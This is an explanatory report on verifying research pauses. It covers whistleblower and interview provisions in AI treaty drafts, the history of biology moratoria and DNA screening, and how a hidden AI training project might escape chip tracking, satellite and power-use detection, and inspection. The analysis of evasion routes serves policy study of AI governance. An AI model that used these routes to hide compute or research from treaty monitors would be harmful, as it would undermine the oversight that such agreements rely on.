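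Rotblat accepted that citizens of a police state would find it much harder to report violations. He thought that a government that refused to join the treaty would reveal its intentions, and that the treaty would help by placing international monitoring offices inside such countries. This seems optimistic, since a police state can watch who enters the offices. His other suggestion, which needs less courage from individuals, was that associations of scientists keep a register of experts in the relevant fields and investigate when several changed jobs or stopped publishing.

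To deal with hoaxes, he proposed ignoring anonymous reports and punishing deliberate lies. These rules might have discouraged Curveball, but they would also discourage honest people who can't safely give their names.

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft by disarmament advocates, includes part of his idea. According to TRANSCEND's *Protecting Whistleblowers*, the convention would protect people who report suspected violations and give them a right of asylum. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* puts more weight on what outsiders can learn from social media and commercial satellite images, which doesn't require anyone to betray an employer.

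### Whistleblowers in AI treaty drafts

Proposals for an AI treaty rely heavily on insiders, because a small research project leaves few physical traces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers as highly feasible within a year, while most of the technical methods it considers need years of development.

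The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the most detailed whistleblower provisions. Members would have to offer asylum and safe passage to anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and to their family. Members could not enforce confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers, and retaliation would violate the treaty. The commentary on the draft notes that neither the NPT nor its safeguards protect informants in this way. The commentary also mentions paying whistleblowers, but the draft leaves this out because governments might see it as bribing their citizens to betray them.

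*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is more favourable to paying whistleblowers. The model would be an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But that money comes from the offenders, and a government caught running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine, so an AI treaty would need its own reward fund or something like Szilard's rule.

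Rewards and anonymity would probably bring in more false reports as well as true ones. Suppose a country has 50,000 AI researchers and one in 1,000 sends a mistaken or malicious report each year, while one other person reports a real project. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If inspectors couldn't tell the 51 reports apart, they would have a 39 percent chance of visiting the right site.

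Interviews can expose a secret project even if no one comes forward. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would question people who used to do the banned research or who work in related fields, and would track where they work. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000. If 50 of them worked on a secret project, inspectors interviewed 500 of the 5,000 at random each year, and each project member questioned had a 5 percent chance of giving it away, the interviews would have about a 22 percent chance of exposing the project in a given year. For a project with five members, the chance would be about 2.5 percent.

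The result of an interview also depends on who else is in the room. The draft would let a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, whereas Scher and Thiergart want interviews to take place in neutral locations with guarantees of safety. Iraq is the closest test of this. In 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad for questioning. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, but only ten had accepted the inspectors' terms, and no interviews had taken place abroad. The scientists may have had nothing to reveal, but they also had good reason to fear what would happen to relatives who stayed behind.

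Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. These could make real recruitment riskier, because a researcher who gets an offer can't tell whether it is a test and may report it to be safe. Lie detectors are less promising because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, although the CIA requires them for its staff.

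No government has tried any of this on a secret AI project, and nobody knows whether researchers in Chinese or American military laboratories would trust a foreign promise of asylum. The number of potential whistleblowers may also shrink. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps eventually all of it. If AI systems did most of the work and a project needed ten people instead of 300, it could fill its posts by approaching 50 people. If each of them had a 1 percent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody did would be 61 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, it would be 95 percent. Governments could instead monitor the AI systems, which would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but they could do so only on computers they knew about.

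## Have scientists kept their own moratoria?

Biologists have tried several times since 1974 to halt certain experiments by agreement, and the US government has twice imposed similar pauses through its research grants. Only one of these pauses has clearly been violated. Inspectors and informants matter most when someone is hiding a programme, whereas biologists who agree to a pause usually work in the open and know most of the people who could carry out the experiment. Often, though, no law enforces their agreement.

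| Pause | Who called it | How long it lasted | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | 11 American scientists | 7 months | None |
| Transmissible H5N1 influenza, 2012 | 39 influenza researchers | 1 year | None |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | US government | 3 years | Disputed |
| Gene-edited babies, 2015 | Organisers of a scientific summit | No end date | He Jiankui, 2018 |
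| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | No end date | None |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | US government | Now a permanent ban | None |

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result. Some worried that a bacterium carrying a dangerous gene might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the first kind gave bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have. The second joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method, signed the letter.

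Many European biologists had heard about the letter before it appeared, because two of its signatories described it at meetings in Belgium and New York. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that two researchers who hoped to use the method then joined with ten others to write to the European Molecular Biology Organization. They evidently expected the pause to end, because they asked not only for safety recommendations but for special laboratories where they could do risky work.

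The pause ended in February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced it with rules that matched laboratory precautions to each experiment's estimated risk and kept only a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the work proved safer than many had feared. The guidelines still apply to institutions that NIH supports, as NIH (2026) explains in a summary of planned changes. In *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency proposes replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards.

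Scientists kept the 1974 pause, but it required little of them. It covered a few experiments for seven months, and everyone knew a conference would soon reconsider it. The known breaches came later, under the NIH guidelines. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again, and the public learned of the breach only months later. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on one patient in Israel and one in Italy without his university's approval. He lost research grants and resigned as head of his division.

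### The H5N1 pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study human influenza. The US government had funded both projects. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, an American advisory board reviewed the two papers and asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish them without the methods. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results already submitted for publication.

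In January 2012 the papers' main authors and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they agreed not to make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals or experiment with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. They extended the pause to a year and ended it in January 2013, saying that some countries had met the conditions for safe work and others were close.

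Both papers had appeared in full by then, because the advisory board had changed its mind after seeing revised versions. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before publishing, and had granted it. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it did not prevent the original experiments or their publication. The people who called the pause also decided when it ended, and they had careers in the research they were pausing.

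### Pauses through government grants

The US government paused funding for a wider class of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, in October 2014 after several accidents at federal laboratories. The pause covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. NIH stopped 21 projects at first and later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review for such proposals.

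Whether anyone broke this pause depends on how it defined restricted research. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance was supporting with NIH money. In 2021 NIH said that mice infected with one of the modified viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the charge. NIH maintained that the work had never met the definition of restricted research, while some critics thought it obviously did. The dispute doesn't establish where COVID-19 came from. A rule about what an experiment might produce requires someone to predict the result, and the people who understand the experiment best usually want to do it.

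On 5 May 2025, the day before a new review policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave them 120 days to write the new policy and required them to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH ended its support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended its support for the rest.

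The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July, almost eleven months late. It bars federal money for work that could seriously harm society, for example by making a biological agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment. Borderline proposals go to an independent panel. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such experiments, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern that stopping carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

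The policy states in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. The 2025 order had given officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal funding, and to propose a law if they needed one. The policy, published almost fifteen months after the order, says only that a working group will explore the matter.

### He Jiankui

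The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical to alter the DNA of human embryos, and so of the resulting children and their descendants. *Trust in Science*, published before anyone was known to have done this, compares the response with Asilomar: scientists talked informally, published a call for a ban on certain uses, then held a larger conference. At that conference, in Washington in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

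Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced that he had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. One woman had twin girls in 2018, and another had a baby in 2019. The children had little to gain, because clinics can already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child by washing the sperm. The editing also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and it may have caused other changes.

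Several people could have stopped He Jiankui. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy by email in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved. Researchers at Stanford who knew of He's intentions had also warned him. None of them is known to have told the Chinese authorities or the public before the twins were born. Some of the people who took part didn't understand what they were doing. Chinese investigators found that He had forged an ethics approval and had other men give blood in place of the fathers, who had HIV, because China did not allow people with HIV to have fertility treatment.

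Chinese guidelines had forbidden such work since 2003 but set no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research.

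He seems to have expected praise, and he fits the unilateralist's curse fairly well. Hundreds of laboratories could have edited an embryo, and the scientist who went ahead had an unusually favourable view of the results. No other case became public in the seven years after the twins' birth, though others showed interest. A fertility clinic in Dubai wrote to ask for training, and in 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to make edited babies too. Russian health officials called this premature, and Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead.

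Some companies now say they want to make embryo editing safe enough to use. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study this, and said it would not try to create a child unless the research showed it was safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Two others, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have similar aims. Earlier that year, in May, three professional societies for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium. The norm against making children from edited embryos now has organised, well-funded opponents. But they present themselves as wanting to meet at least the 2015 condition about safety, which suggests that openly defying the norm would still harm them.

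### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse them all. Immune systems, and the viruses and enzymes that normally keep bacteria in check, often depend on the shape of molecules, so they might not recognise or stop mirror bacteria.

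In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and published a 299-page technical report with the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that several of them had once considered making mirror organisms a long-term goal, but changed their minds after doing their own analysis. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US government grant for research on mirror cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

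Institutions have responded faster than they did to earlier warnings. A fund set up to discuss the risks has held meetings at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and in Manchester, and another conference took place in Singapore in September 2026. The Russian-language news site KZ24 reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board also warned that self-replicating mirror cells could spread with catastrophic results. Under the American policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal grants can't pay for it.

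Almost everyone agrees that nobody should build a mirror organism, but Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving difficult. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but research on them also brings mirror life closer. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* points out that there is no established way to decide which of this research to restrict.

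The moratorium has held so far, but this is weak evidence because nobody could have broken it yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology perhaps ten to thirty years away. Some scientists gave up work they had planned, which is better evidence. They did so before any company or institute depended on the research, which is presumably the easiest time to stop.

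### What can reach a private or foreign laboratory

Apart from law, five things can stop a biologist: losing grants, being unable to publish, being turned down by an ethics board, being disgraced, and being refused supplies. Some of these can stop many more biologists than others.

| Lever | Privately funded laboratory | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Only if its institution also takes public money | Only if it takes money from the country with the rule |
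| Journals | Only if it wants to publish | Only if it wants to publish |
| Ethics boards | Where a law, hospital or employer requires approval | Depends on local rules |
| Reputation | If it needs partners, staff or investors | If it needs colleagues abroad |
| DNA suppliers | If the supplier checks all its customers | If its own supplier checks orders |

The threat of losing grants can affect privately funded work at a university. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes federal money for life sciences must look for and report dangerous experiments that others fund. If it violates the policy, it can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, so a university has good reason to watch what a rich donor pays for. A company that has never had a grant is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Grants can also cross borders, as when American money paid for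 Fouchier's work in the Netherlands.

Journals act after the experiment is over, when the virus may already be in a freezer. He Jiankui's paper on the twins never appeared in a journal, but that did not protect the children. Journals can make dangerous work less attractive to scientists who want credit for it, but a company can make money without publishing, and a weapons laboratory would rather not publish. The American policy only suggests that editors consider a stricter review.

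Ethics boards didn't stop him either, because he forged the approval. A hospital that had checked directly with the board might have caught him. Concern for their reputations probably deters most scientists, but it didn't deter him because he thought he would be famous. This deterrent also depends on people speaking up when they learn of a plan, and his confidants mostly kept quiet.

Control of supplies is the only one of the five that can stop work regardless of who is paying. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the mid-2000s, companies could voluntarily use screening software.

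On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, 15 months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that a government institute has tested, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The policy will also require machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to block unauthorised jobs. It comes fully into force in October 2027.

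But the policy covers only grant-funded work, so a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole US market, which isn't surprising, since they compete with firms that save money by not screening. Bills are before both houses of Congress. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks access to the American market may persuade foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. That seems plausible for large exporters, but much less so for a firm that sells only in its own country, or for a government that makes its own DNA.

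### Did the pauses hold only because little was at stake?

Mint lists five conditions that made the mirror-life moratorium hold. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, the pioneers were willing to abandon their work, and there were few enough of them to coordinate. No commercial money had gone into building the organisms, and no state was competing to be first. A sceptic would say that the last two conditions explain nearly all of the moratorium's success, and the history partly supports this.

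Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was only beginning in 1974. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November of that year, during the pause, and the patent eventually earned more than $200 million. But Boyer's company, Genentech, dates from 1976, after the pause had ended. The San Francisco breach came in 1977, in a race for a gene with obvious commercial value. Companies without federal grants didn't have to follow the NIH guidelines but generally did, at a time when Congress was considering laws that would have bound them.

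Military interest supports the sceptic's case even more strongly. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was starting to use the new genetics in its secret weapons programme. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, and laboratory guidelines would not have changed the Soviet government's mind.

Embryo editing fits the sceptic's claim less well. Fertility treatment is a large international business, and some parents would surely pay for a child with a lower risk of disease, yet for years no clinic is known to have followed He Jiankui. Self-restraint isn't the only reason. By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications to do so, which stops private companies as well as universities. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic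 disease can also choose an unaffected embryo without editing. So although there was money in the field, breaking the rule may not yet have been very profitable.

A pause is also harder to maintain when more people could break it. If each of 40 researchers, about the number who signed the H5N1 pause, independently had a 1 percent chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance that nobody did would be 67 percent. With 1,000 researchers, a violation would be almost certain. A small field can rely on its members' promises for a year or two, but a large one needs a way to restrain people who made no promise as well.

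Scientists gave up experiments they wanted to do, partly because they feared the harm, so low stakes alone don't explain why these pauses held. But no purely voluntary pause in biology has yet had to withstand large profits or a military race. A pause on embryo editing may be the first to face large profits, since investors are now funding the research while professional societies are still asking for a halt.

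## Could a hidden AI project be found during a pause?

Most proposals for an AI pause rely on controlling supplies, with AI chips in the place of synthetic DNA.

### Why the proposals focus on chips

Developers make AI systems more capable by using more computing power (compute), more or better data, and better learning methods (algorithms). Anyone can copy data and algorithms, and no government can count the copies. But compute comes from specialised chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity.

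Very few companies can make AI chips. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Three firms make nearly all the fast memory used with them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. They think a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

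Chips also use a lot of power. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts, about as much as the average American home. A data centre with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and gives off nearly all of that as heat, so it needs large power connections and industrial cooling equipment.

In these ways chips resemble enriched uranium, but they are far more common, and millions are already in ordinary commercial use. Control of the supply chain is also incomplete. China is building its own chip industry, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

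### What the draft treaty would control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published this draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out.

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Some other proposals would set the ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher.

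Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared data centre. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and list their locations and serial numbers. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored site but could still use them remotely.

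The same chip can train a new model or run an old one, so inspectors would need to know what each chip is computing as well as where it is. They would watch the sites with cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared calculations to check the results. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slowing the connections between chips could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

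Koopmanschap and Barten expect a treaty to be able to shut down chips that governments already know about, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the measures dealt with these known chips, and fewer with finding chips that governments didn't know about.

The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

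### A million missing chips

The best public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research group. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to owners in China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

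A million chips could fill a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each. There is no evidence that anyone has gathered them like this, and many presumably belong to universities and small firms that never appeared in Epoch's sources. A million is a rough upper limit on the number of chips a hidden project could have.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has traced only about 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for very large sites and used public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. A government would probably find far more if it demanded sales records from every manufacturer and distributor and punished owners who failed to declare their chips. This might not work on owners who were working for the government itself.

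Once inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the number of hidden chips should stop growing, and it may even shrink as chips wear out. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, a million would fall to about 350,000 after ten years. The main risk to a treaty therefore comes from chips hidden before it takes effect.

### How small a data centre can governments find?

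Whether anyone can find a hidden data centre depends mostly on its size. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the amount of computation at which the draft treaty bans training, and how easy they are to find if nobody has tried to hide them. Sizes are in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing capacity of a single H100 chip.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easy to find |
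|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | Very difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Allowed outside monitored sites |

Satellites are good at finding large data centres because the cooling equipment looks out of place. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a fairly small building but needs cooling normally found on much larger ones. With a tenth of that computing power, its rooftop equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. In one test, a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to show exactly where the limit lies.

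Electricity records lead to a similar result. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres using more than 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is comparable to the more than 700 nuclear facilities the IAEA already monitors. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, which is what 100 H100s need, and millions of other commercial buildings use similar amounts.

Deliberate hiding makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They note that their 10,000 threshold for reliable detection rests on a single study of public images, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

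Agencies would combine satellite images with other evidence. Suppose images have a 40 percent chance of revealing a hidden site, purchase records a 30 percent chance, and informants a 20 percent chance. If these chances are independent, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one method reveals the site, even though each method alone would probably fail.

The draft treaty's limit on training is far below what satellites can enforce. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed it in 12 days, and in a year could complete a run about ten times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Finding clusters of this size would therefore depend heavily on sales records, inspections and informants. However, the limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. A small project could exceed it and still be a long way from superintelligence.

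### The hidden project in Plan A

Plan A, a proposed 2029 deal between the United States and China, assumes that someone will cheat. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story, which is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries trace existing chips through customer records and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, reports the project's estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of the chips. The million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for are about 5 percent of the total, so governments would have to cut the missing share by about two thirds to reach 1.5 percent.

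In the branch of the story where China cheats, its hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The whole world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research and development. The hidden project therefore has about 0.25 percent of the world's compute, or 0.5 percent of what had been going into research. The forecasters gave an 80 percent chance that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute in the year before the deal, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

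Half a million H100-equivalents could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 34 minutes, and the looser limit of 10^27 in a little over three weeks. Yet the forecasters calculate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. They reason mainly that progress depends on compute, and the project has very little compared with what the leading companies would have used.

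The length of the delay depends on how much compute speeds up research. Suppose the leading companies would have needed one more year to reach superintelligence, and the hidden project has a two-hundredth of their compute. If the speed of research were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years. If speed grew with the square root of compute, it would need about 14 years, and with the cube root about six. The deal has to last 11 years, so the plan would work in the first two cases and fail in the third. Nobody has established which case is closest to the truth. The forecasters disagreed about this part of the scenario and regard it as very uncertain.

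The hidden project can also take ideas from outside. If other developers find better algorithms, it can use them as soon as spies steal them or researchers publish them. Plan A is meant to limit this by restricting research on algorithms and making permitted AI systems more capable mainly through extra compute, which the hidden project can't copy. The hidden team could still work out the forbidden algorithms itself, but it would have to test them on its own small supply of chips.

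The forecasters also think that a project of this size would very probably be found, and that by 2040 better lie detectors and monitoring would make governments confident that no such project existed. That confidence depends on inventions that may not arrive. Even without them, a project that needs ten years is much easier to catch than one that needs ten months.

The harm a hidden project does also depends on what everyone else is allowed to build. In Plan A, other developers keep advancing under supervision until 2035, so a small secret project would spend its first years behind them. Under the draft treaty, they would stop at the 2025 level or lower, so a cheater would need much less progress to get ahead. A complete shutdown of chip production would have the same drawback, because 100,000 hidden chips would matter more if nobody else had any. But a lower limit also means the cheater starts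 further from superintelligence.

### The people who could do the work

A hidden project needs researchers as well as chips, and the number of people who could help depends on the work. Only a few hundred people may be able to help with a project at the frontier. The draft treaty cites the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a leading model.

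The estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies comes from lists of contributors. Six developers named 2,708 people in total in their model reports, and the estimate allows for others, such as Anthropic and xAI, that had not published enough detail. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Makers of AI hardware employ roughly a million people, though few of them design chips, and tens of millions of people know at least the basics of AI.

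These estimates vary as widely as those for Soviet weapons scientists, probably for the same reason. A few hundred people may be able to lead a frontier project, while tens of thousands could improve some part of it. A government could keep in touch with most of the 5,000 but hardly with millions, and someone outside the known group might have the important idea.

Far more people are willing to work on advanced AI now than ever offered to work for a "rogue" state, because the work is legal, well paid and admired. Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, expects that under a ban, criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. At the leading companies, that would be like going from 5,000 staff to between 50 and 500. That would still be enough for a serious project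 if they all worked together, but they would be spread across many countries, and most would have no large supply of chips.

Established companies would be the easiest to check. Auditors could work in their offices, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at nuclear power plants, and use AI tools to search the companies' code for forbidden methods. Academics working alone would be harder to find, but would probably make slower progress. A state project would be the most dangerous because it could have both good staff and a secret data centre. Other governments would depend on intelligence services and whistleblowers to expose it.

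### Research is harder to see than training

A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place or connected by fast links, but a researcher can often test an idea on a handful. Scher cites an analysis that found developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

That is only half of what the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring, so someone could do forbidden research without breaking the rules on chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

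But many ideas that work in small experiments are useless in large ones. Some of the most important advances in algorithms have also had different effects at different scales, so a researcher couldn't judge their value from a small test. To find out which ideas work at scale, a hidden team would eventually need more chips, which would make the team easier to detect. Nobody has established how much the need for more chips would slow the team down.

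Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research. A team that found a better method and wanted to use it in a large training run at a declared data centre would have to submit its code, and reviewers might notice a technique that wasn't on the approved list. Inspectors could then test finished models for abilities that the declared training wouldn't explain. Current tests can't settle that, because nobody can reliably predict what a given amount of training will produce. Neither check works on a team with its own large secret data centre, which is why Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem.

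The rules would also have to define which research is forbidden. Reviewers would face the same difficulty as those who had to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train, for example, may work just as well on a general-purpose one.

### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a hidden project needs. The compute required to train a system of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If a dangerous system needed 10,000 H100-equivalents today, it would need about 120 after four years at that rate, and 14 after six. The project would shrink from a size that satellites would usually detect to one that wouldn't be monitored under the draft treaty.

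The draft treaty allows officials to lower the limits quickly as algorithms improve. But eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the draft rejects as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about Plan A. Once a university could train a dangerous system on its own hardware, neither country could be sure the other wasn't doing so.

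This is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips. At the historical rate, the compute requirement would fall from 10,000 to 100 H100-equivalents in a little over four years. If progress slowed in proportion to research effort, which Scher estimates would fall to a tenth of its earlier level, the same drop would take about 42 years. So the restrictions could be very useful even if some people ignored them, as long as enough others obeyed.

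Progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of average progress. A new approach that didn't need much compute could damage a treaty far more, perhaps with little warning. A ban makes such a discovery less likely in any given year but can't rule it out.

### Models that anyone can download

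By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had openly released many of them. The draft treaty would let people keep using these models because its drafters saw no way to prevent it.

The draft would instead cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. This is a weak point, because the largest cluster it leaves unmonitored could reach that cap in about ten weeks. Governments would have to rely on most people obeying the law, and on informants and investigators to find those who didn't.

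However, existing open models offer only a partial way around the treaty. Most were behind the best private models when they came out, and a pause would prevent developers from releasing better ones. Anyone who starts from an old model still needs compute and good research to get far beyond it. Delaying a pause makes the problem worse, because each stronger model that developers release before it gives cheaters a better starting point.

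### AI agents instead of willing researchers

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. If they can do AI research, a hidden project no longer has to find hundreds of people willing to break the law. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used its own models to rate the work. "Led" also includes work under human supervision, so the figures don't mean that the company could manage without a quarter of its researchers. But even if the figures are much too high, the change within six months was large. It is now harder to defend the view, given in the 2025 paper on the draft treaty, that existing AI systems weren't obviously capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence just by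 running.

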